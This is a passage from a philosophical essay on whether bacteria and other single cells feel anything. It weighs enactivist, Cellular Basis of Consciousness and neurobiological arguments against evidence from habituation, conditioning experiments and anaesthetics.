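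In *The only wrong cell is the dead one*, Heras-Escribano, Noble and de Pinedo García (2013) suggest that we can sometimes understand living processes better as dispositions than as norms. Salt is disposed to dissolve in water, but it doesn't follow a rule in doing so. Similarly, *E. coli* is disposed to tumble less often when an attractant binds to its receptors. An enactivist can fairly say that this leaves out how the cell's dispositions work together to keep it alive, but we can add that fact without saying that the cell ought to do anything.

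Even if these critics are right about norms, they have not shown that bacteria feel nothing, since a newborn baby can be in pain without following any rules. An enactivist could also avoid the objection by weakening the first premise to say only that the cell responds differently to things that lengthen its life and things that shorten it. But the third premise would then be harder to defend, because feeling would have to follow from this difference in response.

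### Colonies and immune systems

The first premise is about autonomous systems in general. Thompson points out that insect colonies and immune systems may also be autonomous, although we do not usually think of them as individuals that feel.

A honeybee colony depends on its workers to raise new bees, gather food and build the comb. When the nest gets too cold, workers warm it by shivering their flight muscles, and when it gets too hot, they cool it by fanning their wings. The colony therefore seems to respond to threats to its own survival. If that is enough for sense-making, and sense-making requires feeling, then the colony feels something beyond whatever the individual bees feel.

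The immune system raises the same problem inside a person. It renews its own cells, distinguishes many microbes from the body's own tissues, and changes its responses after an infection. If it were sentient in its own right, each of us would contain a second subject whose feelings we knew nothing about.

The argument might also apply to businesses. In his preface to *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, the cybernetician Stafford Beer argues that firms, universities and whole countries are autopoietic, and therefore alive by Maturana and Varela's criterion. He admits that Maturana, Varela or both may disagree. But anyone who accepts both Beer's claim and the five-step argument has to explain why a company that adapts to a fall in sales does not experience the fall as bad.

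Some biopsychists may accept that colonies feel. They already ask people to set aside their intuitions about bacteria, so it would be odd for them to rule out colonies just because the idea seems strange. Those who do want to rule colonies out could say that only molecular systems with a membrane are sentient, but then they need to explain why the membrane matters. On the enactive account, a cell makes sense of its surroundings because it is autonomous and adaptive, and a colony may be both. Thompson concludes that if all life is sentient, the reason must go beyond autonomy and sense-making.

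One could also deny that colonies and immune systems are autonomous. An immune system, for example, depends on the rest of the body for its energy. But a bacterium also needs energy from outside, so this kind of dependence can't disqualify the immune system. Even if every supposed counterexample failed, the third premise would still need a defence.

### From sense-making to feeling

The wording of the third premise makes it look more plausible than it is. Thompson describes motivation as directedness that arises from "feeling pulled and pushed". By that definition, anything with motivation feels, but we need a reason to think that a bacterium has it. Bacteria do have motivation if the word just means a tendency to approach some things and avoid others, but it does not follow that they feel. "Valence" has the same two meanings. In 2011 Thompson connected the "significance" part of sense-making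 with affect, so the premise could seem true to someone who already counts affect as part of sense-making.

Thompson does not think the premise can be defended by saying that feeling is part of what "sense-making" means, in the way that being unmarried is part of what "bachelor" means. We can describe a cell that produces itself, responds to threats and moves towards food without mentioning feeling, and without any apparent contradiction. People experience their own purposes as wants and feelings, but this does not show that every purpose must be felt.

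This reply isn't conclusive. Scientists discovered that water is H<sub>2</sub>O, which no one could have learned from the ordinary meaning of "water". Perhaps sense-making and feeling are connected in a similar way. If so, we would need evidence for the connection, which analyzing the words could not provide.

The other defence is an inference to the best explanation. A doctor can infer an unseen infection because it explains a fever, and perhaps we should likewise infer that bacteria feel because this best explains what they do. Thompson replies that as long as we seem able to explain sense-making without mentioning sentience, we have no compelling reason to infer it. In *E. coli*, biologists can already follow the signal from the receptors to the motors.

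Probability makes the problem clearer. Let *F* be the claim that a bacterium feels and *B* the behaviour we observe. Bayes' theorem gives

$$\frac{P(F\mid B)}{P(\neg F\mid B)}=\frac{P(B\mid F)}{P(B\mid \neg F)}\times\frac{P(F)}{P(\neg F)}.$$

If the bacterium is just as likely to swim towards sugar whether or not it feels, the first fraction on the right is 1, and someone who thought there was a 10% chance that it feels should still think so after watching it swim. If feeling made the behaviour twice as likely, the 10% would rise to about 18%. So a biopsychist needs to find something bacteria do that is more likely if they feel.

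She might object that this treats feeling as an extra cause added to the chemistry, when the feeling may just be some of the chemistry from the cell's point of view. If so, we should not expect the feeling to explain anything that the chemistry leaves out. This view is reasonable, and many people hold something like it about the human brain, but it does not tell us which physical processes are feelings. We have good reason to think that some brain processes are, because people can tell us what they feel, but we still need a reason to think the same of processes in bacteria.

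Thompson points out that he could also stop seeing animals as sentient if he attributed sentience only where an explanation required it, and that some philosophers say the same about other people. He is right that this requirement can lead to absurd results if we apply it to behaviour alone. But we have other evidence about people and many animals. Each of us knows from our own experience that at least one human being feels, and other mammals have brains much like ours. A bacterium has much less in common with any creature that we know to feel.

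Thompson also thinks it is legitimate to assume that sense-making involves feeling and see where that leads. If the assumption helps scientists develop better models and experiments, that would count in its favour. This seems fair up to a point, but a useful assumption can be false. Biologists have learned a great deal by asking what a gene would "want" if it were trying to spread, without concluding that genes want anything.

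Self-production could still be relevant to feeling without producing it. Panpsychists have to say which collections of matter make up a single subject, a problem the philosopher Gregg Rosenberg calls the "boundary problem". Thompson suggests that self-producing systems may provide the boundaries. But this assumes that the matter in the bacterium already feels, which is a much bigger assumption than the one it was meant to support.

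### Dennett's point of view without experience

Some philosophers, including Daniel Dennett in *Consciousness Explained* (1991), think that self-preservation creates a point of view but does not by itself create experience. Dennett describes a time before life when there were causes but no purposes or interests. Then simple things appeared that could copy themselves and act to avoid falling apart. Dennett thinks anything that can do this has a good of its own, and with it a point of view from which events are favourable, unfavourable or neutral. It also has to distinguish itself from everything else, or it would waste its efforts on preserving the rest of the world.

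An enactivist could have written much of this, but Dennett does not think the first self-preserving things were conscious. He says they had no idea of their interests, though we can say what those interests were without being arbitrary. In his account, consciousness comes much later, and human consciousness depends heavily on language and culture.

By a "point of view", Dennett means only that a cell sorts events into good, bad and neutral, which is the weakest of the senses described in section one. Jonas also required the cell to be concerned about its survival, so Dennett's sense is too weak if he is supposed to be explaining concern. But Weber and Varela need to establish much more than Dennett does. They argue from a cell's need to its having a "subjective perspective", and Dennett can accept the need, and even a perspective of sorts, without accepting that there is anything it feels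 like to be the cell.

Many philosophers reject Dennett's theory of consciousness because they think it leaves out experience, but they can still accept what he says about the first organisms. For example, someone who believes that experience began with the first nervous systems can agree that earlier organisms had interests.

### Thompson's transcendental argument

Thompson has another argument for extending feeling to all life, which does not depend on what best explains a bacterium's behaviour. This is his transcendental argument, which asks what we have to presuppose in order to recognise anything as alive. It runs roughly as follows:

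1. To recognise something as a living individual, we have to see it as producing itself and making sense of its surroundings.
2. We cannot get this way of seeing from physics and chemistry alone. It depends on our own experience of being alive.
3. That experience includes a feeling of being alive, and our feelings about things in the world are changes in it.
4. So we are justified in extending this kind of feeling to everything that is alive.

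The first two steps come from Jonas, and the objections to his mathematician God apply here too. The third is more distinctive. On this view, when someone burns her hand, the pain is a change in how it feels to be alive, so feeling that something is bad already involves feeling oneself. This may well be a good description of human experience.

The trouble is the fourth step, which has the same weakness as Jonas's principle that only life can know life. The weakness can be seen in a passage that Weber and Varela quote, where Jonas says that we know causality from the effort it takes to act against the resistance of things. Even if nobody could understand force without ever having pushed anything, we don't conclude that a falling rock feels effort when it breaks a branch. Similarly, people may need to have felt alive to understand what life is, and still be able to recognise life in something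 that feels nothing.

Thompson acknowledges other limits. Only people who reject scientific naturalism, roughly the view that science sets the terms for all our knowledge of the world, can accept the argument. It also does not answer a biologist's questions, such as whether a swimming bacterium senses its own movement or whether anything it senses is pleasant or unpleasant. He calls it a "meta-argument" because it is about how we can understand life at all. But the dispute is about whether a bacterium finds sugar pleasant, and accepting the argument does not settle that.

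### Thompson's change of mind

Thompson used to be more sceptical about feeling in bacteria. In *Mind in Life* (2007), he tentatively restricted sentience to animals with nervous systems and gave three reasons. By 2022 he no longer found any of them compelling.

The first, from the philosopher Susan Hurley, was that a creature can be conscious of something only if it can form intentions about it. Thompson now thinks this confuses having a feeling with being able to recognise it as one's own. A creature might be in pain without being able to think about its pain or decide what to do about it.

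The second was that consciousness involves an implicit awareness of oneself, which seemed to require a nervous system. Thompson now thinks this overlooks the possibility that a bacterium senses itself as it moves. That is a fair point, but what we know about chemotaxis does little to support the possibility. When Macnab and Koshland suddenly changed the concentration around their bacteria, the cells responded as if they had swum somewhere new. So a cell cannot tell from this signal whether it has moved or the water around it has changed. Bacteria may sense their own movement in some other way, but someone would need to show that they do.

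His third reason was that if even cells are conscious, it is hard to explain how consciousness relates to the unconscious processes that keep a person alive. Thompson now says this argument failed to distinguish feeling from more sophisticated kinds of awareness. It also failed to distinguish a free-living cell from a cell that is part of a body. A free-living bacterium might feel something even if a liver cell does not.

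Thompson's view of cognition also changed. *Mind in Life* described life as autopoiesis plus cognition. In 2011 he wrote that he would now call single cells sense-making but not cognitive, if "cognitive" means being directed towards objects as having more to them than one perceives at the moment. A person who sees the front of a house takes it to have a back, and Thompson did not think a bacterium does anything like this. But a creature could lack this ability and still feel, so the change did not require him to deny that bacteria are sentient.

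Thompson says that he now has no difficulty seeing bacteria as feeling when he watches films of them. He credits the biologist Lynn Margulis, who showed him her own films of microbes while arguing that they were sentient, and says the experience completely changed how he perceived life. But he does not claim to have shown that she was right. He used to think, tentatively, that bacteria do not feel, and he now thinks the question is open. His reasons are mostly faults he has found in his old arguments, and those faults are not in themselves reasons to think that bacteria feel.

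## The evidence offered for feeling in cells

In *The Psychic Life of Micro-organisms* (1888), the psychologist Alfred Binet credited single cells with perception and choice. The idea came back some eighty years later. *A Rhetorical Genealogy of Bacterial Psychology* (Saltmarsh, 2019) recounts how Julius Adler, whose mutant bacteria swam to sugar they could not use, cited Binet when he argued that people could learn about their own psychology by studying bacteria.

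In *Behavior of the Lower Organisms* (1906), the zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings described one amoeba chasing another, catching it, losing it and catching it again. He was convinced that if amoebae were large enough for people to see every day, people would credit them with pleasure, pain, hunger and desire on the same grounds as they credit dogs. But he thought people would do this because it helped them predict what an amoeba would do next, and that no experiment could show whether an amoeba was conscious.

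Jennings was right that being small is no reason to deny that something feels. But people also see feelings where there are none. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of two triangles and a disc moving, and nearly all the viewers described the shapes as characters who chased, bullied and fled from one another. So we need better evidence that a cell feels than how it looks when it moves.

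### The Cellular Basis of Consciousness

The psychologist Arthur Reber and the plant biologist František Baluška think they have evidence that cells feel. They call their theory the Cellular Basis of Consciousness (CBC). In *The CBC theory and its entailments*, Reber, Miller and colleagues argue that all living organisms, and only living organisms, are conscious and self-aware and have experiences with a positive or negative valence. On this view, life and sentience began together in the first cells, at least 3.4 billion years ago.

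Reber and Baluška's main argument, as Thompson reports it, is that a cell without feeling could respond only in fixed, reflex-like ways. They think the first cells must have been able to feel, because fixed responses would not have kept them alive in changing surroundings. *Debunking a myth*, a critique of claims about plant consciousness, objects that cells can adjust their behaviour a great deal without being conscious. In *E. coli*, for example, the same amount of attractant can lengthen a run or make no difference, depending on what the cell encountered in the previous few seconds, and biologists can explain this by the methyl groups on its receptors.

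Reber and colleagues also find it "simply inconceivable" that "dumb" mechanisms built by genes could produce everything bacteria do. They think it improbable because each ability would have had to evolve separately. But feeling would not have greatly reduced what had to evolve. A cell that felt hungry would still need receptors to detect food, some way to store information about the recent past, and motors. Abilities also need not evolve entirely separately, because they can share parts. *E. coli*'s different receptors all use the same few proteins to control its flagella.

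Reber and colleagues' third argument, which they call the "Emergentist's Dilemma", is that nobody can explain how a feeling species could have descended from ancestors that felt nothing. It resembles Jonas's argument from continuity and has the same weakness. Mallatt and Feinberg reply in *Consciousness is not inherent in but emergent from life* that organisms have many features their ancestors lacked, and they think consciousness emerged as nervous systems became more elaborate. Reber and colleagues admit that they face their own dilemma, because they have to explain how the first cells came to feel when the chemicals they formed from did not.

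They also use "sentience", "cognition" and "consciousness" as loose synonyms, which they consider an advantage. Robinson, Mallatt and colleagues (2024) object in *Cell consciousness*, a reply in the same journal, that something can process information without feeling anything. If cognition and consciousness are the same thing, showing that a cell remembers something is enough to show that it is conscious, with no need to ask whether it feels.

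### Getting used to a tap

The best-established kind of learning in single cells is habituation, in which an organism gradually stops responding to a repeated stimulus. *Stentor*, a trumpet-shaped pond cell that can grow to more than a millimetre long, contracts when something jolts it, probably to escape predators. Rajan and Marshall (2024), in *Cellular cognition*, describe how it becomes less and less likely to contract when an experimenter keeps tapping it gently. It still contracts if the experimenter taps harder or shines a light on it, so it has not simply run out of energy.

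Rajan and Marshall have proposed a mechanism for this. In their model, touch receptors open channels in the membrane, and the cell contracts if the resulting electrical signal crosses a threshold. Some receptors stop working after use, and the cell recovers as it makes new ones.

A much simpler version with invented numbers shows why a habituated cell can still respond to a hard tap. Suppose each tap disables 10% of the receptors that still work, so that the fraction working after *n* taps is 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>. If *F* is the force of the next tap, the cell contracts when

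$$F \times 0.9^{n} > 1.$$

The cell contracts at the first four gentle taps, each with a force of 1.5. On the fifth, the signal is 1.5 × 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or about 0.98, so the cell stays still. A hard tap with a force of 4 would instead produce a signal of about 2.6, and the cell would contract. Light presumably acts through other receptors, which the taps don't affect.

In 2024 Lina Eckert and colleagues modelled habituation with two chemical circuits in series. In one, the response suppresses its own cause. In the other, the stimulus triggers the response but also blocks it by a second route. The model reproduces several features of habituation in animals, including faster habituation to weaker or more frequent stimuli, recovery after a rest, and faster habituation when the stimulus resumes. It doesn't reproduce dishabituation, where the response comes back after a different stimulus. The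 model shows how a cell could habituate, but its proteins are abstract, so it doesn't identify the mechanism in *Stentor*.

Habituation would be weak evidence of feeling even if nobody knew its mechanism. Alden Spencer and Richard Thompson, who drew up the standard list of its features in 1966, studied it in a leg reflex of cats whose spinal cords they had cut off from the brain. Few people think that those spinal cords felt the stimulus. Someone who accepts the CBC could say that the nerve cells in the cord did feel it, but that assumes the theory that habituation is supposed to support.

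*Stentor* also behaves in ways that look more like a change of mood. In 1902 Jennings reported that when he kept irritating *Stentor roeselii* with a stream of particles, it first bent away, then reversed the beating of its hair-like cilia, then contracted, and finally let go and swam off. An attempt to repeat this in 1967 failed, but it used a different species that swims away more readily. Joseph Dexter, Sudhakaran Prabakaran and Jeremy Gunawardena found the sequence in *S. roeselii* in 2019, although cells varied in how closely they followed it. The choice between contracting and letting go was consistent with a fair coin toss. The sequence could be read as growing annoyance, but a cell could also produce it if each response had a higher threshold than the last.

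The slime mould *Physarum* is a single cell with many nuclei that can spread over several centimetres. According to *Perspectives on Principles of Cellular Behavior from the Biophysics of Protists*, it can learn to ignore chemicals it normally avoids, and one slime mould can pass this on to another by fusing with it. In 2019, Aurèle Boussard and colleagues habituated slime moulds to salt, which normally repels them, and found that they absorbed sodium in the process. The slime moulds kept both the sodium and the habituation through a month of dormancy. When the researchers made untrained slime moulds absorb sodium for two hours, they behaved as if they had been habituated. The memory of the training may therefore be little more than the salt itself, which would also explain how it passes between cells when they fuse.

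### Can a cell learn a connection?

In associative learning, an organism connects two events, as Pavlov's dogs did when they learned that a sound meant food. Many scientists doubt that single cells can do this, and the experiments testing it have a troubled history.

In the 1950s Beatrice Gelber repeatedly lowered a wire into a dish of the single-celled *Paramecium aurelia*. On some trials she coated the wire with bacteria, which paramecia eat. Afterwards the cells gathered on a clean wire, as if they had learned to expect food there. Donald Jensen objected that bacteria from the wire had got into the water, so the cells might only have stayed near the food. Gershman, Balbi and colleagues (2021) argue in *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* that scientists dismissed Gelber too quickly and that her critics' points can be reinterpreted. Their argument is a good reason to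 repeat her experiments, but it does not settle what, if anything, her cells had learned.

Later experimenters trained *Paramecium caudatum* with a vibration followed by an electric shock, until the vibration alone made the cells react. *Molecular circuits for associative learning in single-celled organisms* notes that the effect lasted for the rest of the cell's life, but the experiment did not rule out pseudo-conditioning, in which shocks make a cell react to almost anything, including vibrations it has never connected with a shock. *Learning in a simple biological system* reports early studies in which another ciliate, *Tetrahymena*, learned to avoid light, and a later study that failed to replicate them.

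The most substantial recent claim is about amoebae. *Amoeba proteus* normally crawls towards the negative electrode in an electric field. *Evidence of conditioned behavior in amoebae* describes an experiment that combined the field with a peptide that attracts the cells, then tested whether they would keep their new direction under the field alone. It reports that they did, for 44 minutes on average, and that a related species behaved similarly. *Cell Motility and Cancer* puts the number of cells tracked at more than 700. Carrasco-Pujante, Bringas and colleagues (2021) support the finding with a comparison between species in *Associative Conditioning Is a Robust Systemic Behavior in Unicellular Organisms*, but several of them also worked on the first study. Replication by an independent laboratory would be much more convincing.

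All these cells are eukaryotes, which have a nucleus and are usually far larger and more complicated than bacteria. Reber and colleagues say that bacteria also learn associations, but Robinson and colleagues find no convincing evidence of it. Some bacteria seem to anticipate events. When a mammal swallows *E. coli*, for example, the bacterium first gets warmer and then runs short of oxygen, and it starts preparing for low oxygen when it warms up. Robinson and colleagues attribute this to natural selection, which favoured mutations linking the two responses, so a bacterium can respond this way without having experienced the sequence before.

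If the amoeba results hold up, *Debunking a myth* is wrong that cells can learn only in non-associative ways, but it would not follow that amoebae feel. *Molecular circuits for associative learning in single-celled organisms* points out that networks of chemical reactions can in principle carry out any computation a neural network can, and so could store an association. Some philosophers and biologists think that a much richer kind of associative learning is a sign of feeling, but nobody has found that kind in a cell.

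### What anaesthetics do to cells

Anaesthetics seem to offer a more direct test, because they remove feeling in people. Many also stop plants and single cells, including paramecia, from responding to stimuli. Reber and colleagues ask why an organism would be sensitive to compounds that block pain if it could not feel pain.

We know that an anaesthetic removes feeling in people partly because patients can tell us afterwards that they felt nothing. A paramecium can't tell us this, so we know only that it stopped responding. Even a person can stop responding and still feel. Surgical patients often receive a second drug that paralyses their muscles, and a few have woken up during an operation, fully aware but unable to move.

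Anaesthetics also affect many parts of a cell. Robinson and colleagues list their main targets in humans, which include several kinds of ion channel and receptor, as well as microtubules, the stiff protein tubes that help shape the cell. Plant cells have many of the same components, so it is not surprising that anaesthetics affect them too. In the 1870s Claude Bernard found that ether could stop seeds from germinating, but this is not a reason to think that seeds need to feel something in order to sprout.

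According to Thompson, the argument would succeed only if anaesthetics stopped bacteria from responding too, and if researchers showed that the drugs always work by targeting sentience specifically. The second requirement is very hard to meet, because researchers would need a way to identify sentience in a cell other than by its responses.

Reber and colleagues also ask why plants would make their own anaesthetics when wounded if they were not sentient. Robinson and colleagues answer that compounds such as cocaine and morphine protect the plant by acting on the animals that eat it. Plants keep these compounds in sealed compartments or in specialised cells, and release them when an animal breaks those cells open. The surviving neighbouring cells have barriers against the compounds, which would therefore do little to relieve any pain the plant felt.

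This argument is also in tension with the theory it is supposed to support. *A litmus test for plant consciousness* notes that ether stops a plant's coordinated responses without killing its cells, and that individual cells can be anaesthetized too. The paper presents this as compatible with the CBC. But if ether removes a cell's feeling and leaves the cell alive, then a living thing can feel nothing for a while. Reber and Baluška could reasonably reply that the cell keeps the capacity to feel, as a sleeping person does, but this would mean that being alive is not enough for a cell to be feeling anything at a given moment.

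### Membranes and "nanobrains"

Baluška and Reber have suggested three structures that might make feeling possible in cells: excitable membranes, the protein filaments and tubes of the cell's internal skeleton, and certain proteins with an unusual fivefold symmetry.

A membrane is excitable if a stimulus can make the voltage across it change suddenly. Nerve cells send signals this way, and Norman Cook and colleagues have proposed that the sudden change is itself an elementary kind of sensing. But excitability is very common. Heart muscle is excitable, and so are paramecia. When a paramecium bumps into something, channels in its membrane open, calcium flows in, and its cilia reverse so that it backs away. Thompson suggests that nerve cells are special because large numbers of them connect and synchronise, producing the brain-wide electrical patterns that change as people fall asleep and wake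 up. A single cell does not have these patterns, however excitable its membrane is.

Baluška, Miller and Reber (2021) develop the proposal for eukaryotic cells in *Biomolecular Basis of Cellular Consciousness via Subcellular Nanobrains*. They call the outer membrane the cell's primary "nanobrain" because it carries the sensors that detect the cell's surroundings. The second nanobrain consists of the centrosome, which organises the microtubules, and the surface of the nucleus. They think the two nanobrains descend from two ancient cells that merged, and that vibrating filaments and microtubules contribute to an electromagnetic field that helps the cell integrate information.

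This evidence does little to support feeling in bacteria. Baluška and colleagues list eleven structures that they say support consciousness in cells, but seven of these are either absent from *E. coli* or present only as distant relatives. It has no nucleus or centrosome, for example. They still credit bacteria with "proto-consciousness", but most of the structures they list cannot be what produces it.

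Calling a membrane a nanobrain also assumes that it does for the cell what a brain does for a person. Membranes do gather information and influence behaviour, but so does a thermostat. Thompson objects that even if these structures are essential to a cell's sensing, the theory does not explain why they should produce experience. We cannot fully explain this for brains either, but we have evidence that brains and experience are connected, because damaging or stimulating a brain changes what people say they experience.

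### Axiom or argument

In 2020 Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka reviewed Reber's book *The First Minds*. They accepted that cells have systems that detect problems and trigger responses that often fix them, but saw no reason why such systems should require sentience. They wrote that one can assume these systems involve something like feeling, "but this is then an axiom, not an argument".

This seems right about most of the evidence above. We would expect habituation, conditioning and the effects of ether if cells felt, but only because we have assumed that feeling shows up in these ways. We would also expect them if cells had the right receptors and chemical circuits and felt nothing.

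Thompson answers, as he does about sense-making, that an axiom can be justified by the research it leads to. So far the CBC has gained little support this way. Gelber could have baited her wire, and Eckert and colleagues could have written their equations, without any view about whether cells feel. A result would support the theory only if people who think cells feel nothing would not expect it. One such result would be that every anaesthetic acts on the same process in all cells, and that blocking this process stops flexible behaviour but leaves simple reflexes intact. Even that would not prove that the process was feeling. But anaesthetics are known to act on many different targets, which suggests that there is no such shared process.

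The critics sometimes claim too much as well. Robinson and colleagues argue that a few reactions and a fairly simple set of equations describe how a bacterium chooses its direction, "leaving no place for consciousness". But someone may one day describe a human brain with equations, and people would still have feelings. They also say that a bacterium makes no real choice because its current state determines what it does, but the same may be true of people.

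Robinson and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from brains. Damage to certain regions can end consciousness, and electrical stimulation can produce sensations. Researchers have reconstructed a Pink Floyd song from recordings of listeners' brain activity. This shows that human experience depends on the brain, but it doesn't rule out feeling in things without brains. Robinson and colleagues say that all the standard theories restrict consciousness to animals with sufficiently complex brains, but by their own summary, one of these theories, integrated information theory, allows some consciousness even in simple non-living systems. Their claim that there is no evidence of consciousness in bacteria is better supported. That lack of evidence is a good reason to doubt that bacteria feel, but it doesn't show that they don't, because nobody knows exactly what produces feeling.

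### Sentience from a moving cytoplasm

Dicks, Pohl and Botha (2026) argue in their review, *Bacterial Sentience Is Determined by the Stochastic, Chaotic, and Deterministic Behavior*, that bacteria are conscious and that their sentience comes from the movement of particles in the cytoplasm, the crowded fluid inside the cell.

Much of what they describe is ordinary biophysics. The cytoplasm of a resting bacterium behaves somewhat like glass, and metabolism makes it more fluid, so that larger particles can escape from where they were stuck. To estimate the forces involved, they divide thermal energy by the size of a protein about 10 nanometres across. At about 300 kelvin, this gives

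$$F=\frac{k_BT}{a}\approx\frac{(1.38\times10^{-23})(300)}{10^{-8}}\approx 4\times10^{-13}\text{ newtons},$$

or 0.4 piconewtons. They also cite work by Divya Choudhary and colleagues showing that genes in *E. coli* can switch on and off chaotically under chemical stress. Dicks and colleagues think such unpredictability protects a population, because cells that respond differently are unlikely all to die from the same sudden change.

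None of this measures feeling, and the step to sentience comes from a definition. Dicks and colleagues define bacterial sentience as the ability to respond to stimuli, and to events in the cytoplasm, by passing on signals that turn genes on or off. Bacteria certainly meet that definition, but so does a patient under general anaesthesia, whose cells keep switching genes on and off throughout the operation. *E. coli* swimming towards sugar would not count, because the signal goes from the receptors to the motors without switching any genes.

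The review has no new data, and at one point it describes sentience as "measured in terms of genetic responses". It cites Robinson and colleagues, who use "sentience" to mean feelings, but it does not show that genetic responses involve feelings. Its title, like Foster's phrase "sentient surface" in 1883, refers to responsiveness.

Dicks and colleagues also suggest that sentience may arise from quantum effects, though they acknowledge that this is highly debated. One simulation they cite found that the quantum states of potassium ions last about 100 picoseconds inside a membrane channel. The memory that *E. coli* uses to steer lasts about four seconds, 40 billion times longer. Even if quantum effects influenced a bacterium's behavior, we would still need a reason to think they made it feel anything.

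They conclude that sentience "must be encoded in the DNA". Baluška and Reber had made a similar claim, which Ginsburg and Jablonka called a category mistake. There are genes for particular proteins but no gene for being alive, because life depends on how the whole system works. Ginsburg and Jablonka think the same is true of sentience.

### What happens to a cell's feelings inside a body

A human body contains about 30 trillion human cells. If all of them feel, biopsychists need to explain what happens to those feelings, since a person does not seem to experience 30 trillion separate sets of feelings. Thompson points out that this resembles the "combination problem" that panpsychists face with particles.

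Reber and Baluška say that each cell keeps its own sentience and also contributes to the person's. They compare this to implicit learning, in which people pick up patterns without being aware of them. Thompson compares it to Leibniz's example of the sea, whose roar is made up of the sounds of individual waves that we don't hear separately.

The theory claims that the body contains trillions of separate subjects, so it has to explain how their feelings produce another subject. The comparison with Leibniz's example leaves this out, because the example already has one listener, who hears many sounds together. Baluška and colleagues suggest that the cells' information fields overlap to form a larger shared field. This might help explain how cells coordinate, but it is not clear how sharing information would turn many subjects into one.

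The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, contains about four-fifths of the brain's nerve cells. A few people are born with almost no cerebellum, and although they usually have trouble with movement and speech, they are clearly conscious. This counts against the idea that a mind is an aggregate of its cells' consciousness, because if feelings simply added up, people without a cerebellum should lack most of the experience that other people have. Reber and Baluška could reply that it matters how the cells are connected, which is very plausible. But if connections between cells explain why a person feels, it is no longer clear why we should think that each cell feels on its own.

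Robinson and colleagues cite another objection, that if every nerve cell were conscious, the nervous system could not do anything unconsciously, yet it does many things this way, such as reflexes. The conclusion that not every nerve cell is conscious does not follow, because a nerve cell could feel something that the person does not.

One could also say that cells lose their separate feelings when they become part of a body. That avoids having trillions of subjects in one person, but Reber and colleagues cannot easily accept it, since they hold that all cells are sentient. We would also have to ask whether the cells from Henrietta Lacks's tumour, which researchers have grown in laboratories since 1951, began to feel when a surgeon removed them. White blood cells pose a similar problem, because they crawl through our tissues, chasing and swallowing bacteria much as Jennings's amoeba chased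 its prey. If that behaviour is evidence that the amoeba feels, it should be equally good evidence that the white blood cell does.

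## What feeling may require beyond need

Anyone who says that a bacterium needs sugar but feels nothing should be able to say what the bacterium lacks. The usual answer is a nervous system, but that is incomplete without an explanation of what a nervous system does that could produce feeling. Neurons are cells too, and much of what they do, such as passing on chemical signals and changing the voltage across a membrane, also happens in single-celled organisms.

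### Sensing and feeling

The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio thinks that a nervous system lets an organism feel the state of its own body. In *Feeling and Knowing* (2021), he distinguishes feeling from sensing, which all organisms do. A bacterium senses conditions and responds in ways that keep properties such as its acidity within workable limits. Damasio calls this a "non-explicit" kind of intelligence but denies that it is mental. He uses "intelligence" very broadly, and Lundh's (2025) review of the book, *Feeling and Knowing. Making Minds Conscious*, quotes a passage in which he grants some of it even to viruses, although they have no metabolism and he does not count them as alive.

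On Damasio's account, feeling began when nervous systems started to monitor and map the body's interior. The organism experiences its body's condition as hunger, thirst, pain or well-being. He thinks neurons can do this because of their unusually close contact with the body. Many neurons that carry signals from inside the body lack myelin, the fatty insulation around other nerve fibres, so nearby molecules can change how they fire. They also lack the barrier that normally separates neurons from the blood. The brain can also change the bodily state it is registering, for example by speeding up the heart, whereas looking at a tree does not change the tree.

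This would explain why feelings are good or bad, since they reflect how well the body is doing. Damasio can also explain why anaesthetics affect cells without concluding that cells feel. He accepts that the drugs suspend sensing in bacteria and plants, but he thinks they stop human consciousness because it depends on sensing. Lundh is less sure, and asks whether a bacterium's sensing might be more like human sensation than people want to admit.

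The best reply to Damasio is that a bacterium's sensors are in even closer contact with its body than our neurons are with ours. The receptor Tsr responds to the proton motive force, which drives the cell's motors, and the cell can raise or lower that force by swimming elsewhere. No insulation or barrier separates the receptor from the rest of the cell. If feeling comes from close two-way contact between a sensor and the rest of the body, this behavior, called energy taxis, seems to qualify.

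Damasio would presumably point to the nervous system's map, which brings together information about many organs, while Tsr mostly influences the motors. But a hospital monitor also brings together a patient's heart rate, temperature and blood oxygen, and nobody thinks the monitor feels ill. So his theory needs both the map and the close contact. A bacterium does not have both, which is enough to separate it from a person. But Damasio has not explained why having both should feel like anything, so his theory is more convincing about what feelings register than about why they exist.

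### Three stages from sensing to sentience

Feinberg (2025), in *Neurobiological emergentism*, puts more weight on how complex the nervous system is. He divides the evolution of sentience into three stages:

| Stage | First appeared | Examples | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5–3.4 billion years ago | *E. coli*, *Amoeba*, *Stentor* | Sensing but not sentient |
| 2 | About 570 million years ago | Animals with simple nervous systems, such as nematode worms | "Presentient" |
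| 3 | 560–520 million years ago | Vertebrates, insects, octopuses | Sentient |

He gives three reasons for denying that *E. coli* is sentient. First, he thinks mental images depend on neural maps, such as the one in which neighbouring points on the retina correspond to neighbouring points in the brain, and *E. coli* has no such maps. Second, it lacks the neural structures that support emotions and bodily feelings. Third, its behaviour is reflexive and, like photosynthesis, has a complete molecular explanation.

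The first reason has little to do with pleasure. Feinberg counts seeing and hearing as sentience even when they are neither pleasant nor unpleasant, and he says that bodily and emotional feelings do not need such precise maps. The second reason therefore matters most for whether sugar is pleasant to the cell, but it is close to saying only that a bacterium has no neurons. The third reason, like Robinson and colleagues' argument from equations, would also count against feeling in people.

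These reasons rest on a theory of emergence. An emergent feature belongs to a whole system and arises from the interaction of parts that lack it, as life arises from molecules that are not alive. Feinberg thinks sentience emerges when a brain has enough neurons (roughly 100,000 or more), enough specialised types of neuron, and enough levels that influence one another in both directions. *E. coli* uses some feedback to adjust its receptors, but it has nothing on this scale, and even a single neuron is a far more complicated cell than a bacterium.

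Emergence does not settle when feeling began. Feinberg thinks life is emergent too, so a biopsychist can say that feeling emerged along with it. Feinberg argues that differently built brains can produce sentience, because vertebrates, insects and octopuses evolved complex brains separately. But he judges that insects are sentient because their brains have the features on his list, so insects can't be independent evidence that those features produce sentience.

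### Open-ended learning

Ginsburg and Jablonka criticized Reber for offering an axiom instead of an argument. They look for signs of consciousness in how an animal learns, using a method borrowed from research on the origin of life. Biologists disagree about what life is, but they broadly agree on a list of capacities, such as metabolism, growth and reproduction, that together are enough for it. The chemist Tibor Gánti looked for a single capacity that requires all the others and chose unlimited heredity, the ability to pass on an open-ended range of variations.

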